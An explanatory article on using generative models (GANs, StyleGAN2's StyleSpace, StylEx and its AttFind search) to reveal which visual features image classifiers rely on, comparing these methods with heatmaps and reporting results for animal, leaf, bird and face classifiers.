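# Using generative models to show which visual features an image classifier relies on

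## How can generated images show what a classifier looks at?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to a class, such as cat or dog. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. (Some classifiers score each class separately, so one photograph can count as both "horse" and "train".) The output does not show which features of the picture produced it. A network may give "cat" a probability of 99% because of the shape of the ears, the sofa in the background, or a combination of features that has no name.

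Knowing what a classifier relies on matters most when the stakes are high. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from medical images, where a physician should be able to check whether the program responds to the disease or merely to the patient's age. One way to check is to use an image generator, a model that produces pictures, to alter the image until the classifier's answer changes, and then see what is different. Researchers turned to this approach largely because of the limits of heatmaps, which are older and still more widely used.

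### Heatmaps

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image according to how much they contributed to the classifier's answer. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced one of the best-known versions. It starts from the logit of one class, say dog, and works backwards to the network's last convolutional layer, which is a coarse grid of pattern detectors laid over the image. For each detector, it computes a gradient, which measures how much the dog logit would rise if that detector responded slightly more strongly. Detectors with larger gradients get larger weights, and the weighted sum of their responses is a map of the regions that count towards "dog". *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) notes that such maps are blurred because the grid has far fewer cells than the image has pixels.

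Heatmaps can expose a crude error when the network relies on an object in a particular part of the picture. In one example from *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), the map for a correctly recognised train highlights the lines beneath it, which suggests that the network had learned to detect rails. But a heatmap marks a region without showing whether its colour or its shape mattered, as *Introducing StylEx* (Lang and Mosseri, 2022) points out. *GANterfactual*, a paper on explaining medical images to non-experts, raises the same difficulty about texture. Nor can a heatmap point to overall contrast or brightness, which don't belong to any particular pixels. If a disease alters large parts of an X-ray, the map highlights nearly the whole image, and there is hardly anything to highlight when the network missed an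 object because some feature was absent.

In an example from *A Novel Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model in Image Classification problem* (2023), a network mistook a coucal, a bird of the cuckoo family, for an indigo bunting, apparently because their colours were similar. The heatmap laid over the photograph hid the blue that explained the mistake.

Alqaraawi and colleagues also measured how much heatmaps help people. They asked 64 participants with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs, after studying 12 similar examples per photograph. The half who saw heatmaps beside the examples predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for the others, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Across both groups, participants were right less than half the time on photographs that the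 network got wrong. The heatmaps also drew people's attention to features with a location, such as legs or ears. These made up 84% of the features that the heatmap group listed when asked what they thought the network was sensitive to, and 55% in the other group, which mentioned colour and background more often. The study covered two classes, one network and one type of map, so the exact figures may not apply to others.

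There are also technical reasons to doubt heatmaps. Singla and colleagues cite earlier work in which some heatmap methods gave results that did not depend on the model they were supposed to explain. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) warns that a heatmap may keep highlighting a cue after that location is no longer enough to control the prediction. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) concludes that heatmaps are good sanity checks but offer limited insight beyond that, which seems about right.

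### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to differ for the output to change. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), and held that it should ideally change the input values as little as possible. The usual example is a refused loan that the bank would have approved if the applicant had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000.

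A counterfactual image shows how a change to a picture would alter a classifier's output. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced a method called StylEx developed by a team at Google, uses a classifier for cats and dogs as its example. For a photograph classified as a cat, an explanation could be that if the pupils were larger, the classifier's probability for cat would fall by 10%. A viewer can then see the same cat with larger pupils. A heatmap could at best highlight the eyes, without showing how pupil size affects the classification.

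An image can change a classifier's answer without showing which features the classifier relies on. If a photograph of a cat is replaced with one of an arbitrary dog, the classifier will answer "dog", but the two photographs differ in fur, pose, background and everything else, so we can't tell which difference changed the answer. At the other extreme, an adversarial example changes an image so slightly that people usually can't see the difference, yet it makes the classifier confidently wrong.

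The resemblance between adversarial examples and counterfactuals runs deep. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, show that both come out of the same calculation. Given an image x and a classifier f, find the image x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′ and y′ ≠ f(x),

where d measures the distance between the two images (for instance, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) and y′ is the new class. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes the problem as a single sum to minimise, d(x, x′) + λ·d′(f(x′), y_des). The second term is the gap between the classifier's answer and the desired one, and λ sets how heavily that gap weighs against staying close to the original.

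Browne and Swift argue that the loan example is easier to understand than an adversarial image because it varies income, which people understand, while an image classifier takes in pixels, which mean very little individually. They reject two explanations from Wachter and her co-authors, who thought that research on adversarial examples used unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many pixels, and that the resulting pictures could not occur as real images. Researchers have fooled classifiers by altering a single visible pixel, and that change still explains nothing. Adversarial images can also occur as real images, since they still fool classifiers after someone prints them and photographs the print.

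Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals differently. An adversarial example must be misclassified relative to its true label, while a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual must also be as close to the original as possible, a requirement that is looser for adversarial examples. The true-label test works rather badly for images. If widening a cat's pupils makes the classifier switch to "dog", the picture still shows a cat, so it counts as an error too. Browne and Swift's criterion is more useful here because it requires an explanatory picture to change features that people recognise.

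Freiesleben reports that in 2019 Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples to patterns in the training data that predict the label well but that people do not use. If they are right, a classifier may rely partly on features that no readable picture will show.

### Generators and their controls

A generator narrows the search to pictures that look real. One adjusts the generator's inputs instead of the pixels themselves, and nearly every setting gives a more or less natural image.

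A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph rather than a generated one. Training adjusts D to maximise the average of log D(x) over real images x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z, and adjusts G to minimise the same quantity. As D gets better at detecting generated images, G has to produce more convincing ones. Singla and colleagues chose a GAN because it produces realistic images without requiring a formula for how probable a given image is.

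The list of numbers z is the latent vector, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. Nearby vectors give similar images, so small steps through the space change the image gradually. A step in most directions changes several features at once, such as opening the mouth and darkening the fur. A separable, or "disentangled", control is a single number that changes one visual feature and leaves the rest alone. StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, has many such controls in StyleSpace, a set of its internal values. Editing a real photograph also requires an encoder, a network that finds a latent vector from which the generator can approximately reproduce the photograph.

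A diffusion model instead generates images by removing noise. In training, it learns to estimate the random noise added to photographs, which ranges from a faint grain to complete static. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure static and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps until an image is left. To edit an existing photograph, one can partly obscure it with noise and have the model remove that noise, which preserves the broad layout but may change the details. A classifier's gradients can steer the noise-removal steps towards a chosen class. A diffusion model lacks a ready-made short list of controls like StyleSpace because it starts from a whole field of noise.

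### Turning one dial

Two methods from 2019 used GANs to change an image gradually in ways that alter a network's output. *GANalyze* (Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues, 2019) studied MemNet, a network that predicts how well people will remember a picture. MemNet produces a score rather than a class, but the same principle applies to classifiers. The method searched the latent space of BigGAN, a generator pretrained on a large set of labelled photographs, for one direction θ such that moving any vector z to z + αθ would raise MemNet's score by α. Training minimised the average squared difference between the shifted image's score and the target, which was the original image's score plus α. Varying α then gives a series of pictures from forgettable to memorable. As the score rose, the main object tended to become larger, rounder and more central, while backgrounds became less cluttered and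 colours brighter.

The team then tested the pictures on people. Online workers watched series of 215 images, each shown for 600 milliseconds, and pressed a key whenever an image repeated. They recognised a larger share of the repeats with each increase in α.

GANalyze has two limits as a tool for explaining classifiers. It has no encoder, so it can alter only pictures that the GAN itself made, and its single direction changes every relevant feature together. To show that enlarging the object improves memory, the team had to train another direction for object size alone. *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) later replaced the single direction with several and reported a steeper rise in memorability per unit of α than GANalyze (0.90 against 0.52).

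*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* applies to classifiers that choose between two classes, and it works on real photographs because it includes an encoder. Singla and colleagues divided the range of the classifier's probability into equal steps and trained a conditional GAN, which takes an instruction along with the latent vector, to redraw an image for any requested step. The training enforces three conditions: the result should look real, the classifier should give it the requested probability, and reversing the change should restore the original. With a classifier for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), redrawing chest X-rays for a higher probability of the disease made the heart larger, although nobody had given the generator any information about heart size.

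Singla and colleagues also tested whether the method would reveal a bias they had planted, by training a smile classifier on data in which every smiling face was male. When they moved images towards "not smiling", a separate gender classifier judged that 35% of the results had changed gender, compared with 8% for a smile classifier trained on balanced data. The bias was present in the images, but people mostly missed it. When online workers were asked whether a series showed a change of smile or of smile and gender, they chose "smile and gender" for the biased classifier only 12.5% of the time. Singla and colleagues attributed this to subtle changes spread over large regions of the face, which is a fair description of the problem with changing all the features together.

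*Explaining in Style* compares Grad-CAM, GANalyze and StylEx on a classifier that distinguishes lions from cheetahs. Grad-CAM marks regions of the image, so it cannot show that an attribute such as eye size matters. Maps of this kind also tend to highlight similar regions for similar classes, according to *Looking in the mirror*, which makes them less useful for telling two big cats apart. GANalyze produces a possible counterfactual, showing what a more cheetah-like lion would look like, but it changes all the relevant features at once, so the viewer can't tell which ones affected the score. StylEx changes one attribute at a time, so each shift in the classifier's output corresponds to one visible difference. StylEx's developers picked this example as an illustration, and it is not a quantitative comparison. It also omits an advantage of GANalyze, which is that changing features together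 can reveal those that matter only in combination.

### Used, correlated and causal features

If widening the pupils, and changing nothing else, lowers the score for cat, then the classifier uses pupil size. But Lang and Mosseri state that their method "explains a classifier, not reality". The result does not show that pupil size differs between the cats and dogs in the data, let alone that it has anything to do with what makes an animal a cat.

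A classifier can rely on a feature that has no medical connection to the condition it predicts. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe a classifier that predicts low haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, from photographs of the outside of the eye. StylEx found that the classifier uses eyeliner, predicting lower haemoglobin when the eyeliner is thicker and denser. Eyeliner neither causes low haemoglobin nor is a medical sign of it. The two probably go together in the data because women wear make-up more often than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin. If so, sex is a confounder, a third variable related to both, and eyeliner is a visible stand-in for it.

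These relations need different kinds of evidence. An altered image can show that the classifier uses a feature, provided that only that feature was altered. Counting how often the feature appears with each label in the data shows whether the two are correlated. Lang and Cole-Lewis checked for correlation in this way with a classifier that predicts self-reported race from chest X-rays and that seemed to respond to the position of the collarbones. Collarbones appear in a different position in X-rays of patients lying in hospital beds than in X-rays of standing outpatients, and the team confirmed that the racial make-up of the two sets of images differed in the direction that matched the classifier's response. A feature can also correlate with the label without the classifier using it. For example, dogs may well wear collars more often than cats do in photographs, but a given network may not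 use collars to tell them apart.

Causation is harder to show, and Lang and Cole-Lewis state that their framework does not establish it. Even a genuine sign of disease is often an effect of the disease rather than a cause. Rot on a leaf, for example, may result from an infection. Finding a cause requires changing something in the world and measuring what happens. Goetschalckx and colleagues could do this for memory because they altered the pictures that people then had to remember. But altering an X-ray to show a larger heart does not change the patient, so it cannot test what causes the disease.

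## How is a generator trained and searched for the features one classifier uses?

To change one feature at a time, a generator must be able to draw that feature and have a separate control for it. StylEx aims to meet both requirements in two stages. It first trains a StyleGAN2 generator using the classifier's outputs, so that the generator develops controls for features that affect those outputs. A search procedure called AttFind then tries every control and keeps those that most reduce the classifier's score for a class. The classifier stays fixed throughout.

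### Redrawing a photograph

StylEx starts from a photograph x instead of random numbers and redraws it in four steps:

1. An encoder E compresses x into a vector w of 512 numbers.
2. StylEx appends the classifier's output for the photograph, C(x), to w. With two classes, this makes 514 numbers.
3. A separate affine map for each layer of the generator turns these numbers into style values. An affine map multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, so each style value has the form s = a·w + b·C(x) + c, where training sets a, b and c.
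4. The generator G uses the style values to draw a new image, x′ = G(E(x), C(x)), which should look like x.

*Explaining in Style* leaves out some details, and Google could not release the training code because it depends on internal software. van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, filled in many of the gaps by inspecting the one trained model Google had published and writing to Oran Lang, the original paper's first author. They report that the output appended in step 2 consists of logits and that the encoder has the same design as StyleGAN2's discriminator.

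The encoder gives every generated image an original to match, so the training can compare the classifier's answers to the two. Appending C(x) tells the generator which answer the new image should get. (It also offers a possible shortcut, since the generator could learn to treat C(x) as a switch between the classes.)

### StyleSpace

Each layer of StyleGAN2 produces a stack of feature maps, which are grids recording how strongly a learned pattern is present at each place in the image. Each map, or channel, has one style value that makes its pattern count for more or less. StyleSpace is the set of all these values. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) counted 9,088 in a generator of 1024 × 1024-pixel images, of which 6,048 act on feature maps. The other 3,040 act where the network converts its maps into red, green and blue, and they change only colour, over large areas.

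Earlier methods edited w directly, but each number in w feeds into the style values of every layer, so changing one number shifts many channels together. To compare w with the style values, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and ran 40 pretrained classifiers on them for attributes such as grey hair, lipstick and smiling. They kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common, and scored each set of numbers on disentanglement and completeness. Disentanglement is the degree to which each number controls at most one attribute, and completeness is the degree to which each attribute depends on at most one number. The maximum for both is 1.

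| Numbers edited | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random input z | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Intermediate vector w | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| StyleSpace | 0.75 | 0.87 |

StyleSpace is clearly the best space to search for separate controls, at least in portraits. The scores are weaker evidence about leaves or retinas because they were measured only on face attributes.

Wu and colleagues also looked for local channels, which act on one part of the picture. For each channel, they computed which pixels respond to it and compared those pixels with automatic outlines of regions such as the hair and mouth. In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels acted consistently on a single region. Separate channels controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. In a bedroom generator, only 421 of 5,376 channels were local, so the share of local channels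 varies a good deal with the subject.

### Why the ordinary generator may lack the right control

A generator control that changes earrings doesn't help explain a classifier that ignores earrings. Ordinary StyleGAN2 training doesn't involve the classifier, and it can fail in two ways to provide the needed control.

A generator trained only to make realistic images may not draw the feature the classifier uses, since a retina without a tiny lesion can look just as realistic as a retina with one. Lang and Mosseri bring the classifier into the training because a GAN trained on retinal photographs alone will not necessarily produce the fine signs of a particular disease.

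A generator may also draw a feature without having a single channel that controls it. Wu and colleagues collected 1,000 strong examples of each of 26 face attributes, ranked the channels by how unusual their values were in those examples, and inspected the top 30 by hand. They found at least one controlling channel for 16 attributes. They found none for the other ten, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", which they describe as typically entangled with other attributes.

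StylEx can explain an age classifier even though no single channel makes a person look younger in every respect. AttFind only needs channels that change the classifier's score, and the channels for glasses and white hair each do. A feature that the generator never draws is a harder problem, because no search can find it.

### The training loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. In *Explaining in Style* it is a sum of four terms:

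Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

The adversarial term, L_adv, is the usual GAN penalty for images that the discriminator can tell from photographs.

The path-regularisation term, L_reg, comes from StyleGAN2. It encourages a step of a given size in w to change the image by about the same amount, regardless of the step's starting point or direction. Without a term like this, some small steps might leave the image unchanged while others transform it.

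The reconstruction term ties the new image to the original:

L_rec = ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x′, x) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁.

The first part is the L1 distance between the images, which adds up the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. This is a crude measure of likeness. If the generator draws a cat's whiskers perfectly but a few pixels too far to the left, the L1 distance counts the error twice, once where the whiskers should be and once where they are, and leaving them out might give a lower distance. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) partly corrects for this by running both images through a pretrained network and comparing the network's internal responses, which matches human judgements of likeness better than comparing raw pixels does.

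The third part compares encodings instead of images. The encoder processes the redrawn image, and training penalises the L1 distance between the new vector and the old one. If w contains information about the whiskers and the generator leaves them out, the two vectors will probably differ.

The classifier term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the classifier's probabilities for the redrawn image and for the original:

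L_cls = D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)] = Σ C_y(x′) · log(C_y(x′) / C_y(x)),

where the sum runs over the classes y. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they diverge. Suppose a classifier gives a retinal photograph a 95% probability of disease. If the redrawn version gets 90%, the term is about 0.02. If the generator omits the lesions and the redrawn version gets only 5%, the term is about 2.65. The lesions may cover so few pixels that their absence hardly affects the L1 distance, but the classifier term makes it expensive.

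This term trains the generator to produce images that get the same output from the classifier as the originals, but it doesn't ensure that the output depends on the same details. Lang and Mosseri's claim that it "guarantees" that the generated image will include the subtle details that matter to the classifier is therefore too strong. The term also requires access to the classifier's internals, because training involves calculating how each change to the image would affect the output. One could not train StylEx this way on a commercial classifier that returns only scores.

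The published sum has no weights, but Van de Geijn and colleagues report using weights in training. The reconstruction, adversarial and classifier terms each had a weight of 1. Within the reconstruction term, the pixel distance had a weight of 1, while LPIPS and the distance between encodings each had a weight of 0.1.

### What goes wrong without each part

An ablation removes one part of a method to see what it contributed. The method section of *Explaining in Style* refers to ablations of these losses, but the experiments in the main text remove only the appended classifier output and the classifier term, and remove them together. Without them, the generator for retinal photographs drew every eye as healthy, and no change to its controls could flip the classifier's prediction. The effect was smaller for leaves and almost absent for faces. This is good evidence that including the classifier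 matters when its cues are small, but it doesn't show whether the benefit came from the appended output or the loss term.

The case for the remaining terms rests on reasoning alone. Without the reconstruction term, only the classifier's output would tie x′ to x, so StylEx might explain a picture of a different cat. Without the adversarial term, the images would probably look less realistic, and the classifier's output on an unrealistic image may indicate little about how it classifies photographs.

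Wu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that a close copy is not enough. They fitted generator inputs to real photographs by repeated adjustment, without an encoder. Fitting the style values directly gave the most accurate copies, but editing those copies tended to produce unnatural artefacts. Fitting w gave less accurate copies that were easier to edit. As a compromise, they trained an encoder and then refined its output in about 50 small steps. StylEx also relies on an encoder, and its style values can't take arbitrary combinations of values because they all come from one short vector.

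Van de Geijn and colleagues tried to retrain StylEx, but their results were inconclusive. Training the original took about a week on eight graphics processors, which was beyond their resources, so they used images of handwritten eights and nines enlarged to 32 × 32 pixels. The reconstruction error stayed high for a long time before dropping suddenly, and in some runs it still had not dropped after 50,000 steps. In one run that did converge, the classifier was faulty and labeled every image "8", so the generator had effectively trained without a classifier. They also learned that Google had tried two training schemes, one using only encoded photographs and the other alternating them with random vectors. They didn't know which scheme produced the published results, and only the first converged for them.

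A drawback is that each new kind of image requires training a new generator. So does each new classifier, if its outputs are meant to influence the controls.

### AttFind

The trained generator has thousands of style values, and most of them will have little effect on the classifier. AttFind looks for the few that matter. It works on one class y at a time, with a set of images that the classifier assigns to that class, and proceeds as follows:

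1. For each image, change one style value upwards, redraw the image and record how far the logit for y falls. Do the same downwards, and repeat for every style value.
2. For each style value and direction, average the fall over all the images.
3. Discard any style value that lowers the logit on average in both directions.
4. Select the style value and direction with the largest average fall.
5. Remove the images in which that change lowered the logit by more than a threshold t. These images count as explained.
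6. Return to step 2 with the images that are left.

The fall in the classifier's score for image I is Δ = C_y(I) − C_y(Ĩ), where Ĩ is the altered image. *Explaining in Style* notes that the average of Δ can be used to estimate the average causal effect, a standard measure of the effect of an intervention, in this case altering the image.

AttFind measures changes in the logit because probabilities barely move when a classifier is very confident. If a two-class classifier's logits differ by 7, the leading class has a probability of 99.9%, and reducing the difference to 5 only lowers that to 99.3%. Reducing the difference from 1 to −1 lowers the probability from 73% to 27% and changes the predicted class, though the logit difference falls by 2 in both cases. However, the algorithm as printed uses only the logit of class y, so a change that lowered both logits by the same amount would score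 well but leave the probabilities unchanged.

Step 3 removes style values whose effect on the classifier has no consistent direction. If enlarging and shrinking the pupils both lower the classifier's cat score, pupil size has no simple relation to the score, and the drop may occur because both changes make the picture look odd. But the rule would also discard a feature for which the score really does peak at a middle value. For example, AttFind would miss leaf color in a classifier that scores medium green leaves as healthy and both paler and darker ones as less healthy.

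The search requires generating many altered images. By Wu and colleagues' breakdown of the layers, a standard generator of 256-pixel images has 5,760 style values for its feature maps alone. Changing each value in two directions for each of 250 images produces nearly 2.9 million altered images. Later rounds can reuse the same results because every change starts from the original image.

#### A worked example

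Suppose there are three cat images, A, B and C, three style values and a threshold of 1. The table shows how much the cat logit falls when each style value is changed in its better direction.

| Style value | Image A | Image B | Image C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.30 |
| s2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| s3 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.27 |

In the first round, s1 has the largest mean, so AttFind selects it. Changing s1 lowers the logit by more than 1 in images A and B, so AttFind removes them. Only image C is left for the second round, where s2 scores 1.5 and s3 scores 0.2. AttFind selects s2, which explains image C, so no images remain.

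A simple ranking by mean would have chosen s1 and s3 and left image C unexplained. AttFind never picks s3, although its mean is almost as high as that of s1, because s3 works on the same images. This keeps the list short and varied, which is helpful to someone who has to look through it. But s1 might be pupil size and s3 the shape of the ears, and then the classifier relies on ear shape almost as heavily as on pupils while the list omits it. A feature's absence from AttFind's list is therefore poor evidence that the classifier doesn't use it. (Lang and Cole-Lewis used a modified version of the search for their medical images in 2024.)

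#### When to stop

The text and the printed algorithm in *Explaining in Style* give different stopping rules for the search. In the text, the search ends when it has found M style values, where M is chosen in advance, or when no images are left. The printed loop continues while there are fewer than M style values or there are images left, so it ends only when both of the text's conditions are met.

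In the example, the two rules give the same result if M is 2. If M is 1, the text's rule stops after s1, but the printed loop continues to s2 because image C remains. If M is 3, the text's rule stops after s2, but the printed loop continues to a third round with no images left to average over. The "or" in the loop is most likely a mistake for "and", which would make the loop match the text.

#### Comparison with ranking by association

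Wu and colleagues found the channels for an attribute differently. They took example images that show the attribute and measured how many standard deviations each channel's value lay from its average over all generated images. They then ranked the channels by the size of the mean deviation divided by the spread of the deviations across the examples. A channel ranks high if its value is unusual in the same direction in nearly every example. The method often needs only 10 to 30 examples. For 14 of the 16 attributes that had a controlling channel, the top-ranked channel controlled the attribute.

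This ranking measures how strongly a channel is associated with a class, whereas AttFind measures how changing the channel affects the classifier's score. A channel for collars could rank high for "dog" even if the classifier ignores collars, but AttFind would not select it because changing the collars would not change the score.

The Google team compared the two approaches on a classifier of perceived gender. Changing up to ten style values flipped the classifier's output in 82.7% of images when the values were selected with AttFind, and in 14.3% when they were selected with the ranking. The ranking was never meant to explain classifiers, so it is a weak baseline. Still, both approaches used an ordinary StyleGAN2, so the gap must come largely from how the values were selected.

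AttFind is also the part of StylEx with the best independent support. Van de Geijn and colleagues rebuilt the published age model in another programming framework, ran the search on 250 faces and obtained the same four leading attributes. They used Google's trained weights, so this confirms the search but not the training. They found one discrepancy with the StylEx paper, which gives one face a probability of 17%, while both their version and Google's published code give it 39%.

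### Explaining a single image

AttFind lists the attributes that tend to matter for a whole class. Explaining why the classifier called one particular leaf sick requires the attributes that matter for that leaf. *Explaining in Style* describes two ways to choose them, Independent selection and Subset selection.

Independent selection changes each attribute separately, measures the effect on the classifier's output for this image and returns the k attributes with the largest effects. The viewer sees k altered versions of the image, each with one attribute changed. The project page for *Explaining in Style* presents such an explanation as a row of knobs beside a face. Turning a knob changes one attribute and the classifier's probability.

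The attributes for one image can differ from those for the class. When van de Geijn and colleagues applied Independent selection to a face from the age classifier, the five strongest attributes included a covered neck and a receding hairline, neither of which was among the top four across all faces. Lang and Mosseri describe a more direct version that tests every StyleSpace value on the image itself, so it can pick up a cue that matters for that image and few others.

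Sometimes no single change is enough to flip the classifier's answer, so subset selection combines several. It starts with the most effective change, then adds the attribute that most increases the effect, and repeats this until the answer flips. In an example from *Explaining in Style*, three changes to a leaf each had a small effect on the probability, but together they flipped the answer.

Subset selection is a greedy search, which takes the best next step each time and never goes back. With ten attributes, it needs at most 55 tests (ten for the first step, nine for the second and so on), while testing every combination would take 1,023. However, it may miss a combination whose parts have no effect alone. If a classifier responded only when a leaf had both a brown tip and a pale base, neither change would affect its output at the first step, and the search might start with another attribute.

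Changing several attributes at once can also make the generated images worse. A second replication of StylEx, likewise titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained new models on three datasets at reduced resolution and measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. The distance grew with the number of attributes changed. These models' images were already poor, so the size of the effect may not carry over to Google's models. Still, a classifier's answer that flips only after many changes is less trustworthy evidence than one that flips after a single change, because the classifier may be responding partly to how artificial the image has become.

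## Which features did this reveal in animals, leaves and faces?

The StylEx team tested the method in 2021 on seven classifiers, six of them outside medicine. One of the six distinguished cats from dogs and another distinguished species of wild cat, both using AFHQ, a collection of close-up photographs of animal faces. Two more judged age and gender in FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from Flickr. The fifth sorted leaves from the PlantVillage collection into healthy and sick, and the sixth assigned photographs from CUB-2011 to 200 species of bird.

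According to *Explaining in Style*, the classifiers were versions of MobileNet, a compact network designed for mobile devices, and got at least 95% of their test images right. (That would be remarkable for 200 bird species, so the figure may only refer to the other classifiers.)

The table lists the leading attributes for five of the six classifiers, using the names from the supplementary material to *Explaining in Style*. The bird classifier has two rows because AttFind searches one class at a time.

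| Classifier | Leading attributes, in order |
|---|---|
| Cat or dog | Open mouth; dropped or pointed ears; eye circumference; eye shape |
| Bird species: Brewer's blackbird | Black belly; black upperparts; solid wing pattern |
| Bird species: yellow-bellied flycatcher | Grey head; grey belly and breast; yellow upperparts |
| Healthy or sick leaf | Base leaf colour; rotten tip; spots; blight on the leaf bottom |
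| Perceived age | Skin pigmentation; eyebrow thickness; glasses; dark or white hair |
| Perceived gender | Stubble; moustache; lipstick; eyebrow thickness |

AttFind selected these attributes automatically, but it returns only the position of a style value and a direction in which to change it. Names such as "eye shape" are people's interpretations of the altered pictures. The published examples also show each attribute at its clearest, because the software selected images on which the change worked well. The team separately tested whether online workers, who had not built the system, could recognise the attributes.

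### Cats, dogs and birds

The cat and dog classifier responds to the mouth, the ears and the eyes. Lang and Mosseri say that dogs are more likely than cats to have their mouths open, that cats' pupils are more slit-like, and that cats' ears do not tend to be folded. These differences between the animals may be real, but the altered images only show how this classifier responds, for example that opening the mouth moves it towards "dog".

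An open mouth is the most interesting of these cues because it is temporary, whereas ears and pupils are part of an animal's anatomy. If the classifier uses an open mouth as evidence of a dog, it should assign a slightly higher probability of "dog" to a cat that is yawning.

The order in which AttFind finds attributes may not match the size of their overall effects, because AttFind drops the images it has already explained. The order can also differ from one image to another. In Lang and Mosseri's example animation, the ears come first, the mouth fourth and the slit pupils fifth.

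For birds, *Explaining in Style* reports that the attributes match those in CUB-2011's taxonomy, a list of visible traits such as wing pattern and belly colour. This suggests that the classifier responds to plumage that a birdwatcher would also mention. But the paper presents only two of the 200 species, and the attribute names can be confusing, such as "grey belly" for the yellow-bellied flycatcher. AttFind searches for changes that lower the score for a class, so "grey belly" may describe the altered bird, after the classifier has stopped recognising it.

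If making the belly paler lowers the score for Brewer's blackbird, the classifier uses belly colour for that species, but the drop does not show which of the other 199 species' scores rise. Finding out how the classifier tells two similar black birds apart requires looking at the scores for both.

The supplementary material has no list for the wild-cat classifier. The nearest thing to an illustration is the comparison of lions and cheetahs described earlier.

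### Leaves

The leaf classifier relies largely on visible damage, such as a rotten tip, spots and blight. The team thinks the top attributes match known signs of disease well.

The leading attribute, base leaf colour, is harder to interpret. Yellowing can be a symptom of disease, but leaf colour also varies with species and lighting. If the sick leaves in PlantVillage came more often from pale species, or were photographed in different light, the classifier could do well by using colour without learning much about disease. Comparing healthy and sick leaves of the same species under the same light would help settle this.

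### Perceived age and gender

The word "perceived" is appropriate for the face classifiers because their labels, whatever their source, presumably record how old a person looked in a photograph, or which gender they appeared to be. The classifiers learned to reproduce those judgements, including any mistakes in them. FFHQ's official release does not give anyone's age or gender, and van de Geijn and colleagues could not establish whether Google had used an internal version with labels or a set of unofficial ones.

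The classifier may associate glasses with age because older people in the portraits wear them more often. It may also have learned the association from the labels, if whoever or whatever assigned them judged people with glasses to be older. Adding glasses to a face and measuring the change in the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

The next four attributes for perceived age are the thickness and position of the lips, a fringe, eye make-up, and white or dark facial hair. For perceived gender, they are nose width, eye make-up, a fringe and raised eyebrows. Most of the gender cues are matters of grooming, such as stubble and lipstick, which a person can change in a few minutes without changing their gender.

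*Explaining in Style* warns that such responses may reflect a bias in the classifier's training, so the score can change even when the correct label does not. This applies to every list in the table but is easiest to see with faces.

Eyebrow thickness, eye make-up and a fringe are among the top eight attributes for both age and gender. This may be because the two labels overlap in the data, for example if the people labelled "young" are more often women. Portrait generators may also control these features well, which would make them easy for any search to find. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, 2025) used a diffusion model and also ranked eyebrows and make-up highest for faces. This is some evidence that the result is not a quirk of StyleGAN2, although it is weak unless the classifiers were similar.

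The first attribute for perceived age is named skin pigmentation. If that name is accurate, the classifier's estimate of someone's age depends partly on their skin tone, which could make its errors fall unevenly on different ethnic groups. But the attribute might instead reflect the brightness of the photograph, which also makes a face look lighter or darker. To tell which, researchers would need to measure how the classifier's errors vary with skin tone and with lighting.

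Lang and Mosseri suggest that developers could use such findings to make a classifier fairer by adding training examples that compensate for the bias. For example, they could add more pictures of young people wearing glasses to weaken the link between glasses and age. The proposal is sensible, but the team did not test it by retraining a classifier.

Only the list for perceived age has been independently confirmed. Van de Geijn and colleagues could not reproduce the results for the other classifiers because Google had not published those models and training new ones would have taken too long.

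### How often do the changes flip the answer?

An attribute can shift a classifier's score without coming close to changing the predicted class. To measure the attributes' combined effect, the team altered up to ten of the top ones in each of 1,000 randomly chosen images and calculated the flip rate, the share of images whose predicted class changed.

"Explaining in Style" compared three versions of the method. The first used an ordinary StyleGAN2 and ranked style values by their association with a class, as Wu and colleagues had done. The second kept the ordinary generator but selected the values with AttFind. The third was the full StylEx, whose classifier-specific training uses both the appended classifier output and the classifier term.

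| Classifier | Ranking by association | AttFind, ordinary generator | Full StylEx | Gain from classifier-specific training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 0.5 points |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% | 0.9 points |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% | 9.3 points |
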